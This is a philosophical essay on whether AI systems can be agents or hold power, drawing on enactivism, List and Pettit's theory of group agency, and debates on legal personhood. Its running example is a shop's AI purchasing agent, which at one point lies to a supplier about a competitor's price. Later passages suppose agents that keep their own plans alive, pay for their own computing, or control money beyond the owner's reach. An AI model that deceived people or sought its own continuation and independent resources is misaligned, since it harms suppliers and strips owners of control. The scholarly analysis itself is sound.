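The intentional stance lets an observer identify a system's goal and predict how the system will pursue it. Dennett never offered it as a way to tell on whose behalf the system is acting. If an employer locks the office thermostat at 18 degrees, anyone can predict what the thermostat will do by supposing that it wants the room at 18 degrees, but the staff know that the wish is the employer's. Similarly, we can predict what a human buyer and the owner she works for will do by supposing that both want the shelves full. That prediction would be the same whether the buyer was serving the owner loyally or had quietly taken over the business.

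A supplier who receives a warning from the shop's agent can use the intentional stance to predict that the next order will go to a competitor if he delivers late again. But he can't use it to learn whether he is dealing with the owner, through her software, or with something she no longer directs. To find out, he would need to know what the agent does when the owner tells it to leave the shelves empty, and none of the ten obstacles tested that.

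## Individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity: agency as self-maintenance

To find out whose goal the shop's software serves, the supplier would have to look at more than its behaviour. Enactivists, a school of cognitive scientists who trace minds back to the activity of living things, look at what keeps a system in existence. A bacterium swims towards sugar and dies if it doesn't find any, so finding sugar is, in a plain sense, its own goal.

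In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde turned this idea into a general test. They found most of the definitions then in use incomplete. A standard AI textbook, for example, defined an agent as anything we can view as perceiving its environment and acting on it. This doesn't help us decide whether a thermostat is an agent, because "perceiving" and "acting" are no clearer than "agent". The definitions shared the picture of a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in some environment. Barandiaran and colleagues drew three conditions from this picture. The system must be an individual, distinct from its environment (individuality). It must itself be the source of what it does (interactional asymmetry). And it must act by its own norms (normativity), where a norm, in simple cases, is the same as a goal.

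### A boundary that the system makes itself

An observer can treat any collection of things as a unit. A desk, a lamp, a pen and a computer make up a "workplace" only because they are useful together to someone. A clock's parts are physically linked, but what belongs to it *as a clock* still depends on people who want to tell the time. Barandiaran and colleagues think that most robots are individuals only in these weak senses, because someone has joined their parts and someone finds the whole useful.

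They argue that agents must be individuals in a stronger sense, because otherwise an infinite regress follows. Suppose a thing is an individual only because an observer distinguishes it from its surroundings. The observer must then be an individual too, which requires a second observer, and so on without end. Some things must therefore distinguish themselves from their surroundings. The philosopher Hans Jonas had already said this of organisms. He thought they own their identity, while artifacts get theirs from the people who recognize them. A bacterium literally owns its identity, because its chemical reactions produce the membrane around it, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together for the reactions to continue.

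The regress argument shows only that *some* individuals don't depend on an observer. Once there is one such individual, say a human being, the regress ends, and she can define any number of machines as individuals. To deny that those machines are agents, enactivists need the further claim that nothing whose identity depends on an observer can act, and the regress argument doesn't establish that.

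### What makes a system the source of an action

Every individual constantly exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings, and most of these exchanges are not actions. The source of the energy does not always show which ones are. It distinguishes a cell pumping ions out through its membrane, which uses the cell's own energy, from a cell bursting because water has flooded in. But when a bird glides across a valley, the wind does nearly all the work and the bird moves its wings only slightly, yet the flight is still something the bird does.

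Another approach is statistical. If changes inside a system regularly come before changes in its surroundings and help to predict them, we could call the system the source of the interaction. The usual measures assume that the statistics stay constant over time and that effects are roughly proportional to causes, which is often false of living things. Without a large sample of nearly identical dives and falls, no statistical measure is likely to distinguish a person who dives off a cliff into the sea from one who falls, because gravity and air resistance govern both descents in the same way for all but a split second.

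Barandiaran and colleagues therefore settle for a weaker notion than causation, which they call modulation. A system and its environment always affect each other, but an agent can also change the conditions under which they do so. They write this as three equations:

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=F_Q(S,E)$$

$$\frac{dE}{dt}=G_Q(S,E)$$

$$\Delta p=H_T(S)$$

*S* is the state of the system and *E* is the state of its environment. The first two equations give the rates at which these states change over time *t*. *F* and *G* are the rules that determine the rates. Both rules take both states as inputs, so the first two equations are symmetrical. *Q* is the set of conditions and constraints under which the rules hold, such as whether there is solid ground underfoot. *p* is the part of *Q* that the system can alter at the time, and Δ*p* is a change in it. *H* is the rule by which the system's own state produces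 that change, and *T* is the period over which it does so. The asymmetry is that *E* does not appear in the third equation.

For the diver, *S* includes the state of her leg muscles. When she pushes off, she changes *p* from "standing on rock" to "in free fall", and from then on the first two equations describe her as they do the man who fell. In his case, a gust of wind or a loose stone made the change. The diver's action also depends on parts of *Q* that she doesn't control, because the same push in the middle of a field would only have made her hop. The bird likewise needs to adjust its wings only now and then.

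Barandiaran and colleagues admit that this account is unfinished, since whoever builds the model often decides whether something counts as a condition or as part of the environment's state. For example, a thermostat modulates its relation to the room if we treat the boiler's being on as a condition, but if we treat it as part of *E*, the thermostat and its surroundings merely affect each other.

### Norms and precariousness

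The tremor of a person with Parkinson's disease meets the conditions of individuality and interactional asymmetry, since she is an individual and the movement comes from her own body. Still, nobody would say that she is doing it. Barandiaran and colleagues' explanation is that the tremor is not governed by any norm of hers. By a norm, they mean something a system can fail to meet. Planets have no norms in this sense because they cannot fail to follow the law of gravity. A standard applied by an observer isn't enough either. A river that silts up is bad for shipping, but it hasn't failed to meet any norm of its own.

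Enactivists use what they call precariousness to explain how something without a mind can have norms. Each of the processes that make up a bacterium would run down if cut off from the others, and all would run down without matter and energy from outside. So the bacterium lasts only as long as it keeps doing certain things. This makes some surroundings good for it and others bad, independently of any observer. A rock has no such needs because it persists without doing anything.

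Precariousness alone does not make an agent. In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, an article about enactive theories of agency, Tomczyk (2024) compares a bacterium with a candle flame, which also keeps itself going for a while by drawing on its surroundings. Following Di Paolo's later work, she argues that the bacterium differs because it is adaptive, meaning that it acts to counter worsening conditions, while a flame running out of wax just burns lower.

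Barandiaran and colleagues apply their conditions to five cases:

| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the source of the interaction? | Does the interaction meet a norm of its own? | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the result benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
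| Kitten being warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The gas has no boundary except the walls of its container. Osmosis may benefit the cell by evening out the concentration of sugar, but the cell does not control it. The kitten needs warmth, but its mother moves it somewhere warm. The bacterium controls how often its flagella, the threads it swims with, reverse their rotation, and so tends to end up where there is more food.

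Tomczyk reports that Fred Cummins objected to the verdict on the kitten. If we treat mother and kitten as a single system, the movement originates inside it, and all three conditions seem to hold. Barandiaran and colleagues could reply that the parts of an individual have to keep one another going, and that the mother would survive without the kitten. But Tomczyk thinks Cummins is right in general that the result of the test depends partly on which system an observer decides to examine, and that many enactivists accept this. That brings the enactive view closer to Dennett's than its supporters sometimes suggest.

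### A definition that is not limited to living things

The conditions say what an agent must be like. Barandiaran and colleagues also wanted to describe a kind of organization that would produce these features, without using "agent" or "action" in the description. According to their definition, a system is an agent in a particular interaction with its environment if the following are true:

1. The system is a network of processes. Each process depends on at least one other in the network and supports at least one other, and each would run down in isolation.
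2. The system's environment consists of the outside processes that affect it and that it affects.
3. The system needs certain conditions in order to continue, and these depend on the environment.
4. The system alters the constraints on its interaction with the environment, and the alteration helps to maintain some of the processes that make up the system.

The phrase "in a particular interaction" matters because a kitten that is passive while its mother warms it is an agent a minute later when it crawls towards her to feed.

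This definition doesn't mention chemistry, so the processes could be patterns of activity in a brain, loops of sensing and moving, or social habits. Barandiaran and colleagues say that being alive is sufficient for agency but not necessary. A computer model of a simple robot illustrates what an agent without a metabolism might look like. The robot's activity keeps reshaping the medium that connects its sensors and motors, so repeating a pattern of movement helps to preserve it, as with a habit. There is a good case that some of these patterns qualify as individuals, with the robot as something like their environment, and that they adapt to changes in the robot's surroundings in ways that help them to last.

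The definition is strict in other ways, though. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that a system that only optimizes a function fixed from outside is not a model of an agent. They also think the system as a whole must do the regulating, not a controller inside it that follows a fixed rule, though they are unsure what this implies about reflexes. Developers train language models by optimizing a function they have chosen, so the first restriction seems to count against the shop's agent.

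A language model might still be *part* of an agent. Tomczyk argues that when a person and a device continuously affect each other while working on a task, they form a single system that meets all three conditions, although only the person is alive. She concludes something similar about some groups, whose members set the group's norms by talking to one another. John Mingers objects that a group doesn't produce its members the way a cell produces its parts, and that people can leave a group or belong to several at once. Tomczyk grants that in both kinds of system the living parts are responsible for meeting the conditions. She leaves open whether a wholly artificial system could meet them.

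Tomczyk's argument probably doesn't cover the shop, because the coupling she describes is continuous and the owner looks in only once a week. Even if it did, the agent would be the owner and the software together, with the owner supplying the norms. The software would no more hold power than a bookkeeper's spreadsheet does.

### The verdict on language models

Fifteen years after the original definition, Barandiaran and Lola Almendros, a philosopher of technology, asked whether language models are agents in *Transforming Agency* (2024). They concede that this would be hard to deny on a more traditional theory of mind, which holds that having a mind consists in drawing inferences from representations of the world, because language models do that well. But they think this theory is too permissive because it doesn't distinguish what a system does, such as reaching for a bicycle, from what merely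 happens to it, such as being blown into one by the wind. They therefore check language models against the three conditions.

In their view, language models fail the individuality condition because a model does not produce or maintain itself (people build, store and run it), and its own activity doesn't even directly affect it. They add that it is hard to say whether the individual would be the incoming text, the fixed series of operations that transforms the text, or the hardware, which would be the same if it ran something else or nothing.

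Models also fail the normativity condition, because nothing is at stake for them. A bacterium that stops regulating itself falls apart, but a model is unchanged by giving a wrong answer. The developers supplied the standard that shaped the model, the loss function, which measures how far its predictions were from its training text. As evidence, Barandiaran and Almendros point out that models can often find errors in their own answers when asked, but do not "realize" their mistakes otherwise. Barandiaran and Almendros describe models' output as purpose-structured, because people with purposes wrote the training text, and purpose-bounded, because later training keeps the output within limits that people accept. But they say the model has no concern for whether it achieves the purpose.

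The evidence about errors is the weakest part of this. Barandiaran and Almendros themselves describe newer "reasoning" models, which developers have trained to plan and to evaluate their own steps, and such a model can correct itself without anyone asking. The point about stakes is stronger, and it improves on the older argument that a machine's goals are not its own because they come from its makers. On the enactive view, a bacterium's norm is its own because the bacterium has to meet it to survive, whoever or whatever put it there. A bacterium that chemists had assembled from scratch would have the same norm. By the same reasoning, a model is disqualified because it would be just as well off if it failed, not because a company trained it.

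Language models only partly fail the criterion of interactional asymmetry. A model does nothing until it receives a prompt, and its path to the next word is then fixed apart from some randomness. But each word it produces becomes part of the text it uses to produce the next one. In the equations, this text is a condition under which the model and its user affect each other, and the model can change it. Barandiaran and Almendros compare an ordinary model to something rolling downhill, and say that models can partly escape this by "rewriting the landscape they roll through".

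Barandiaran and Almendros concede that engineers increase interactional asymmetry when they turn a model into an agent. Besides memory and tools, which the shop's agent already has, they list prompts that make a model plan or evaluate its own work, and arrangements in which several models work together. They compare a model that relies on such aids to Leonard Shelby in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and guides himself with notes, photographs and instructions. The comparison is good, but Leonard would plainly still be an agent if he lost his notes, because he has a body to keep alive and his wife's death matters to him. They can therefore accept that these aids increase asymmetry and still conclude that the extended systems are not genuine agents. The shop's agent, which decides for itself when to write to suppliers and leaves itself notes about what to do next, comes close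 to meeting only the asymmetry condition out of the three.

### Memory and self-funding

The definition covers any network of processes that keep one another going, so a software agent might be able to meet the other two conditions without a body, with the help of a lasting memory and an income.

Memory alone usually changes little. The shop agent's file on late suppliers persists whether or not the agent is running, so it is hardly precarious. Suppose instead that the memory has room for only a page, and that the model rewrites the page at the end of every run. A plan then survives only if each run copies it forward, which happens because it was marked as important on the previous page. This plan would persist in much the same way as the simulated robot's habits. If it also led the agent to behave in ways that kept it on the page, for example by summarizing everything else more briefly,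 it would come close to satisfying the definition. The individual would then be the plan, and it would be an open question which part of an AI system should be called the holder of power.

An income would change more, because an agent that had to pay for its own computing would have something to lose. Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, describes an experiment that moves partly in this direction. The agent is a tiny neural network linked to a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly so that no single one can rewrite it. A secret key determines all 416 of the network's weights, the numbers that fix what it computes. At each step the network takes, the blockchain program checks a cryptographic proof that the weights are still the ones registered at the start. When Suzuki substituted other weights, the program rejected the step.

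In an extension of the experiment, the program also deducts 10,000 lamports (the smallest unit of the blockchain's currency) for each step from an account tied to the agent's key, and it blocks further steps once the balance falls to 10 million. Over a run of 168 steps, the balance fell from 12 million to 10.32 million, which left enough for another 32. Suzuki also drained a second agent's account below the limit and confirmed that the program stopped that agent.

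This resembles precariousness, but the operator supplied the money, the agent has no income, and the charge is the same whatever the network computes. The currency comes from a test network and is worthless. Since nothing the agent does can improve its prospects, it is more like Tomczyk's candle than like a bacterium, and Suzuki expressly disclaims any self-maintenance in the biological sense. The agent's identity is likewise still on loan, in Jonas's terms. The key distinguishes the agent from copies and impostors far more reliably than a name would, but other people's computers check the key, and the operator can halt the agent at any time.

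Some earlier systems did have an income. Suzuki cites a program by Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami that sells digital tokens depicting its own evolving form and uses the proceeds to pay for copies of itself. The program's continuation therefore depends on what it produces. But the buyers do the selecting, so the line of copies, rather than any single copy, seems to adapt over time, as a species does.

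Suppose the shop's owner stops paying for the agent's computing and instead gives it a commission on each order, so that it stops running if its money runs out. A bad contract would then be bad for the agent as well as for the shop. The agent's payments would keep the hosting company running it, which would let it earn the money for further payments, so these processes would support each other roughly as the definition requires. The agent would still depend on hardware that it couldn't build, but a bacterium also depends on sugar that it can't make. Some bacteria form spores that lie dormant for years and then revive, and nobody takes this to show that active bacteria are not agents. The same reasoning applies to the objection that the agent risks nothing because someone could restart it from its files.

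The test would be whether the agent adapted, for example by moving to cheaper computing as its funds ran low or turning down work that didn't pay. If it did so reliably, the main reason Barandiaran and Almendros give for denying that language models have norms would no longer apply to it. They could still object that the agent was only following an instruction to stay solvent, but the norm would hold without the instruction, because an agent that ignored its balance would soon stop running. The enactive verdict on present language models therefore looks right by its own standard, but it depends on how people currently build and pay for them, and a change in who pays could overturn part of it.

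### Whether power requires any of this

An entity can meet all three conditions without holding power over people. The bacterium that causes plague meets them, and it killed a large part of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, but no one would say it ruled Europe. On Brey's account, exercising power over someone means deliberately getting them to do something, and a bacterium is not aware that there is anyone to influence.

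The conditions might still be necessary. An enactivist would say that when the shop's agent lied to a supplier about a competitor's price, the exchange mattered only to the supplier. Holding power means being able to get what one wants, and a system with nothing at stake doesn't want anything. Barandiaran and Almendros still think language models can change the distribution of power. They warn that automating work removes people who could have disobeyed or rebelled, which gives more power to the owners of the automata.

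This is a version of the objection that nothing can have goals unless it "gives a damn", a phrase of Haugeland's that the philosopher Anthony Chemero has applied to language models. Precariousness might explain what giving a damn consists in. At the most basic level, a creature cares about food because it will die without it.

Bales points out that Chemero himself thinks people might build future AI models that do give a damn, and he agrees that nobody knows whether the obstacle is fundamental. The enactive definition supports him here because it allows for agents that are not alive. He also replies that a system can be goal-driven in a weaker sense, without caring about anything, and that this may be enough to justify concern.

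Enactivists derive a system's goals from its need to maintain itself. In the argument about AI risk, the goal comes first, whatever it is, and self-maintenance follows as a means of achieving it. The two kinds of system could be very hard to tell apart from the outside, and a supplier who depends on such a system's goodwill would have to take its threats just as seriously in either case.

Bales's weaker sense is enough for the worry that AI systems could do great harm, but doing harm isn't the same as holding power. Someone could accept everything he says about risk and still insist that a system without a stake in anything holds no power and is dangerous only in the way a runaway train is. This position ties power to self-maintenance, but some familiar holders of power aim to stop existing. Certain charitable foundations have charters that require them to give away their entire endowment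 and then close. Such a foundation regulates what it does by a norm and can fail to meet it, but the norm isn't its own survival. An enactivist can answer that the people who run it are alive, as Tomczyk says of groups in general. But they don't risk their lives, or usually their livelihoods, over which hospital gets a grant. The foundation has power over its applicants because it has a purpose for the money and can turn them down, and it keeps that power until it closes.

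## List and Pettit's conditions: agency as representing, wanting and acting

A foundation that plans to close still has a purpose and information about its applicants, and it acts on both. In their book *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that agency requires nothing more than this, and they apply the same three conditions to people, organizations and machines. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, states them roughly as follows:

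1. The system has representational states, which encode how it takes things to be.
2. It has motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be.
3. It can act on its environment on the basis of these states, pursuing its goals in the light of its representations.

If someone wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen and walks there, the desire and the belief explain the walk. None of the conditions concerns life, consciousness or materials. In List's view, agency can run on biological hardware such as a brain, on electronic hardware, or on social hardware, meaning people organized by rules.

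List and Pettit's example of a simple agent is a robot that rolls around a table and sets fallen cylinders upright. Its representational state is a record, from its camera, of which cylinders have fallen. Its motivational state is a stored target that every cylinder should stand. Its program compares the two and drives the wheels and arms. Pauer-Studer, in *A Constitutive Account of Group Agency*, describes the program as the robot's transformation procedure, the method by which it turns its attitudes into movements. A company's equivalent is its rules for making decisions.

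A system could have all these parts and still use them too badly to count as an agent. List and Pettit therefore add three standards of rationality. Laukyte (2017), in *Artificial agents among us*, summarizes them as links between a system's attitudes and its environment, among its attitudes, and between its attitudes and its actions. The robot meets the first standard if it records a cylinder as fallen only when it has fallen. It meets the second if it never records the same cylinder as both fallen and standing, and the third if it goes to the fallen cylinders and leaves the others alone. People regularly break all three standards, so an agent only has to meet them for the most part.

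Laukyte imagines a thermostat with a target of 25 degrees that registers 15 and responds by setting the temperature to 10. Unless it is broken, we can't make sense of it as a rational agent. But an ordinary thermostat seems to pass, which makes the conditions look too weak to identify holders of power. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, offers a way to exclude it by crediting a system with choices only if that explains its behaviour better than a description without choices would. For a thermostat, the mechanical description is simpler and just as accurate. Dennett holds that passing a test like this is what makes something an agent, whereas List treats it as evidence that the system really meets the three conditions, much as the success of physics is evidence that gravity is real.

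### How a board can decide what most of its members reject

Suppose that three directors of a grocery company have to decide whether to replace a soap supplier. The company's rule is to replace him if he has broken his contract (p) and another firm can take over (q), and otherwise to keep him. The directors vote as follows:

| Director | Has he broken his contract? (p) | Can another firm take over? (q) | Are both true? (p and q) |
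|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent. But if the company adopts the majority view on each question, it will hold that the supplier has broken his contract, that another firm can take over, and that these two claims are not both true. It will then have grounds both for dismissing the supplier and for renewing his contract.

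Legal theorists found this pattern in courts. On a panel of three judges, most may agree that a contract forbade an action, and most that the defendant did it, yet most may deny that he is liable. List and Pettit call the general version the discursive dilemma. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) argues that any group that avows purposes will face this dilemma and must resolve it by being rational as a group, because having rational members is not enough.

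List and Pettit also prove that a cleverer way of counting votes won't help. As Pauer-Studer reports their theorem, no method of turning the members' views on connected questions into a group's views can satisfy all four of these conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the method works for any combination of views, provided that each member's views are consistent and complete.
- **Collective rationality:** the group's views come out consistent and complete.
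- **Anonymity:** every member's views count equally.
- **Systematicity:** the group's view on each question depends only on the members' views on that question, and in the same way for every question.

To remain an agent, a group must keep rationality and drop one of the other conditions. List and Pettit think systematicity is the best one to drop. The directors could then vote only on p and q and deduce the rest, in which case the company would dismiss the supplier although two of its three directors think it should not. If they instead voted only on the conclusion, the company would keep the supplier but have no view on whether he had broken his contract. Or they could leave p to the lawyers and q to the purchasing staff, which gives up anonymity as well and is probably closest to how large companies work.

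If the board votes on p and q separately, its verdict can change even when no director's opinion of the dismissal does. Suppose Carla changes her mind about q and now believes that no other firm can take over. Ana still supports the dismissal, and Ben and Carla still oppose it, but q has lost its majority, so the company now keeps the supplier. The company's view still depends on its members' views taken together and on its procedure. List and Pettit say that it supervenes on the members' contributions, which means that it cannot change unless something about those contributions changes.

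The gap can be even wider. Suppose the company adds a third requirement, that the change must save money, and each director rejects a different one of the three. Two of the three directors then accept each requirement, so the company dismisses the supplier even though all three think this is a mistake.

In that case a supplier has lost his livelihood through a deliberate decision that no director would have made alone. The company is the obvious candidate for having exercised power over him. A sceptic could object that the directors held the power jointly, since they agreed to the voting rule and could have waived it. That objection is plausible for three people who wrote their own rules last year, but less plausible for a firm whose rules are older than any of its staff and where nobody who applies them has the authority to change them.

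### What the company shows about machines

Companies were already a problem for the neutrality thesis, because people create them to serve a purpose, yet they seem to hold power. They are also made up of people, offices and procedures, so being composite doesn't make something an instrument either.

This argument works by counterexample, so it can only remove reasons for denying that AI systems can be agents. It cannot show that any AI system is an agent, like a company, rather than an instrument, like a speed bump.

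It also assumes that companies hold power in their own right, but "Microsoft intends to increase profits" could be shorthand for what its managers intend. List replies that social scientists need to assume that some groups are agents. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as rational pursuers of profit, and scholars of international relations treat states similarly. If our best explanations of a thing require it to have some property, we have a provisional reason to think it does. By the same reasoning, the pedestrians who happen to be on a street don't count as a group agent, and neither do workers on strike, because we can explain their behaviour through the individual strikers.

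The discursive dilemma shows that "the company thinks the supplier should go" isn't shorthand for a claim about what most directors think, since most of them, or even all, may think the opposite. This helps answer the objection to indispensability arguments that a useful model may only be a convenient one.

Responsibility raises a similar problem. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel in 1987, almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the courts held no individual responsible to a degree that matched the harm. Pettit uses the case to argue that the company itself should have been held responsible.

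List goes further and suggests that companies *are* AI systems running on social hardware. He borrows from Rohit Parikh's idea of "social software", meaning procedures such as voting systems that carry out computations through people. If List is right, powerful AI systems have existed for centuries. But we learn nothing new about electronic systems by calling companies AI, because electronic systems still have to meet the three conditions on their own to count as agents.

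### Choice and control in a language-model agent

The shop's agent seems to meet the three conditions easily, because it keeps stock records, aims to keep the shelves full and places orders with suppliers. The usual doubt is whether anything inside the language model functions as a belief. List notes that a model may contradict itself from one prompt to the next, and that its output may be only statistically likely text. He answers with Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann's argument that training a system to predict text could lead it to form beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world helps with prediction. Whether training has done this is then largely an empirical question.

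List also cites an experiment by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found that language models had learned internal representations of where places are and when events happened. These representations stayed much the same when the wording of the prompt changed. This is good evidence for the first condition but little evidence for the second, because a model could represent the world accurately without wanting anything.

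List sets three conditions for free will, which he thinks companies can also meet. The system must be an intentional agent, one that acts on beliefs and goals or their equivalents. It must sometimes have more than one course of action open to it, and its beliefs and goals must control what it does. Free will in this sense involves no exception to the laws of nature and doesn't require consciousness.

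List explains control through two counterfactuals, which the shop's owner could test on the agent. Suppose the agent has warned a supplier about late deliveries. The owner could check whether it would have sent the warning if its records had shown the deliveries as on time, and whether it would still have sent it if other things had been slightly different, such as the layout of the records or the phrasing of its instructions. If it would not have sent the warning in the first case but would have in the second, what the agent represented about the deliveries made the difference. If a trivial change of phrasing makes the warning disappear, the explanation has to mention the phrasing, and the agent's "belief" had less control than it seemed to have.

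The second condition raises the old worry about determinism. If a computer's exact state fixes what it does next, it apparently cannot do anything else. List answers that what is possible depends on the level of description. The exact state of every circuit may allow only one outcome, while a coarser description, such as "it wants full shelves and believes the supplier is late", leaves several open. Many philosophers would find this answer too easy, since a coarse description of a falling rock also leaves open exactly where it will land. List has to rely on his first condition to exclude the rock, because we gain nothing by explaining its fall in terms of beliefs and goals.

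List excludes chess computers by the same appeal to explanation, though less convincingly. He says that we can describe one as a mechanism that maps each position on the board to the next. He concedes in a note that the mapping may refer to the function that scores the moves, in which case the description still in effect includes the goal. He would count an AI system as choosing if it were too complex to explain in practice without referring to choices. The verdict therefore depends partly on the state of research. If engineers one day learned to explain a language model as easily as a thermostat, List would presumably not want to say that it had then lost its free will. As a realist, he can say they had discovered that it never had free will, but then nobody can be sure today whether it does.

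Sven Nyholm objects that AI systems act only when someone prompts them, so we should see their agency as part of a collaboration that people initiate and supervise. List compares an idle system to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for a time. He also imagines a drone that guards a coastline for long periods and responds to threats nobody has defined in advance. The drone is the better example, because a person who can wake an idle system when it suits her has a good deal of power over it, while nobody else decides when a hibernating animal wakes.

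### The people inside the company

List grants in a note that companies, unlike AI systems, have human members. Members constitute a group, so their attitudes and the group's rules together fix the group's attitudes, whereas designers and operators only cause an AI system to be as it is. The discursive dilemma therefore has no direct counterpart for AI. List thinks none is needed, because the impossibility theorem was used to rebut the view that a group made of individuals must reduce to them, and nobody thinks the shop's software is made of its programmers.

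He compares designers to parents, who shape their children but aren't normally answerable for what the children do as adults. The comparison shows that creating an agent doesn't make its later actions the creator's own, but it can't show that a designer's creation is an agent, since designers also create things that aren't agents, such as speed bumps.

Laukyte considers the absence of members a structural difference but no obstacle, because a group's agency belongs to the group as a single entity, not to the sum of its members. That is true, but it doesn't answer a critic who thinks members supply something no procedure can. Members can look at what the company is doing, decide that its goal is bad, and change it. Pettit (2023) includes the acquiescence of individuals among five elements of group agency, and only a system with members can have it.

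An organization can hold power even if nobody inside it can change its goals. A foundation's trustees may have no legal way to alter its charter, even if they all come to think it misguided, yet applicants still depend on the foundation. Where members can revise a company's goals, people have some control over the company, which is a reason to think that an AI's lack of members matters more for safety than for whether it holds power. List points out that AI systems could become more autonomous than companies, because a company cannot do anything unless some of its members act. A clerk can refuse to post a company's letter of dismissal, whereas the shop's AI agent can send one without anyone else's agreement.

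A related objection concerns what Pettit calls conversability. We can challenge a company's decision by giving reasons, and a well-run company can answer with reasons. If it can do this only because its employees can reason, a machine with no employees lacks the source of that ability. List replies that different mechanisms can produce the same ability, and that the test is whether the whole system responds to reasons. He doesn't claim that any existing AI system fully does.

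Suppose the supplier writes that a dock strike delayed his soap. The owner would want the agent to withdraw its warning if there had been a strike and keep it otherwise, however well the supplier wrote. Someone could test whether the agent does this by sending it true and false excuses that are equally persuasive.

The test matters because ordinary conversation is weaker evidence of agency in an AI than in a group. According to *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent*, only interaction with other agents can in practice establish that a group is an agent, because its dealings with the impersonal environment don't provide enough evidence. A company that argues a consistent position over several months has shown that its parts work together. But developers train language models on vast amounts of human argument, so a fluent reply to a complaint may show only that the model has learned what such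 replies look like.

### Property, contracts and legal personhood

Companies also have legal standing, which gives them much of their power. They can own property, employ people, make contracts and sue those who break them. A supplier with a contract for five years of orders from a company can borrow money against it, because he knows a court will enforce it even if everyone who negotiated it has left.

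The shop's agent has no such standing in the arrangement so far. It spends money from the owner's account, and the contracts it arranges bind her. If a promise turns out to be worthless, the supplier will sue her, and if she dislikes what the agent is buying, she can ask the bank to stop the payments. The agent can therefore reward and punish suppliers only as long as she lets it use her power to do so.

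This makes a large difference to how much power the two can have, but legal standing is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding power. A criminal gang can't sue anyone or register a house in its own name, but it may still rule a neighbourhood. A shell company with no staff and no business is a legal person, but the person who set it up makes all its decisions.

According to List, some rights, such as human rights, rest on the holder's own moral importance, while others, which he calls derivative, exist because they are useful to someone else. A university has the right to own buildings because it couldn't teach without them, whether or not the university itself matters morally. List proposes that AI systems could receive derivative rights and legal personhood, but only if this served the interests of beings that matter in themselves, above all human beings. He suspects that it wouldn't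 while AI systems have limited autonomy, but that this might change as they become more capable.

In 2017, a European Parliament report recommended that the European Commission explore a legal status for robots, under which the most sophisticated ones might become "electronic persons" responsible for compensating for any damage they caused. Supporters said that robots could then carry their own insurance and would have the same standing as companies but could not marry. The roboticist Noel Sharkey objected that manufacturers were trying to escape responsibility for their machines. List answers that designers, owners and operators would remain liable for their part, just as directors remain liable for what they do even though their company is a legal person.

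That answer deals with liability, but a right to own property would also change who holds power. If the shop's agent owned its budget, the owner could no longer stop it by ringing the bank, and suppliers would have reason to please the agent even when the owner disagreed with it.

The agent might get much of the same benefit without any new law. The owner could turn the shop into a company and appoint directors who sign whatever the agent proposes. The company would own the money, and the agent would decide how to spend it. List expects technology to blur the boundary between social and electronic hardware, and here the two would form one system. Whether the company or the agent held the power would depend on whether the directors could still refuse the agent's proposals, and whether they ever did.

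### Whether an agent must choose its own rules

Pauer-Studer thinks List and Pettit leave out the most important part of agency, which is that an agent has to connect her reasons to her movements herself. Their conditions describe a causal mechanism in which beliefs and desires produce movements. But a hungry person can ask whether she *should* go to the café, and her decision then causes her to go or stay. The robot cannot do this because it has no standpoint from which to accept or reject its program, and Pauer-Studer thinks it has beliefs and desires only in a metaphorical sense.

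List and Pettit say that a board becomes a rational group agent by adopting a procedure such as voting on the premises of a decision. Pauer-Studer replies that choosing a suitable procedure is already something an agent does. Leo Townsend (2013) raises the same puzzle about Pettit's theory in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*. In that theory, members become a group agent by undertaking to reason collectively, but Townsend finds it hard to see how they could do this unless they were already a group agent.

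Pauer-Studer's own solution is a constitutive account of agency, on which certain norms make something an agent. She adapts it from Christine Korsgaard, who says that a house must have walls and a roof to count as a house, and from David Velleman, who holds that agents aim to do what makes sense to them. A group's constitution establishes it as, say, a university or a trade union, and its actions have to make sense in light of that. Her example is Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that split itself into two branches in 1989. The branches competed so fiercely that they weakened the firm even before the Enron scandal ruined it. Each branch was a sound mechanism for winning clients, but together they made no sense as a way for one firm to prosper.

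Pauer-Studer's standard improves on List and Pettit's as an account of what we expect from responsible organizations, but it is less convincing as a condition for holding power. A firm can control a town's only source of work for decades without anyone in it asking whether its goals are worth having. A firm that openly commits itself to ruthless profit could also meet the standard, since exploiting its workers would be consistent with that commitment.

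Pauer-Studer's account also leaves more room for AI than she suggests. In her view, people create groups by founding them and defining their structure and aims. A group agent's first norms therefore come from outside it, and it becomes responsible for living up to them. The shop's owner could likewise write a charter for her agent: keep the shelves full, deal honestly with suppliers, stay within the budget. The agent's lie about a competitor's price would not have made sense under that charter. It is still an open question whether the agent could notice this and correct itself without the owner's help, as Pauer-Studer expects a company's members to do when the company betrays its principles.

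### Unity of purpose

List and Pettit's conditions require a system to have goals, but a system can have several goals that conflict. Shea, in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that this is a problem for realist theories of agency, which require actual representations inside the system. A machine could contain any number of these without their adding up to a consistent course of action. Instrumentalist theories avoid the problem because they attribute goals only to systems whose behaviour fits a certain pattern, which already requires some coherence.

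Shea's example is a guest at a buffet who wants both food and the respect of his friends. He has to weigh these goals against each other in a fairly stable way. If he gorges himself one moment and protects his reputation the next, he undermines his first goal by pursuing the second, and may achieve neither. A system can have this problem even if it plans very well for whichever goal is uppermost at the time. Shea thinks better planning makes the problem worse, since more complicated ways of choosing actions create more opportunities for conflict. He therefore treats agency as a matter of degree that depends partly on how sophisticated a system's mechanisms for coherence are.

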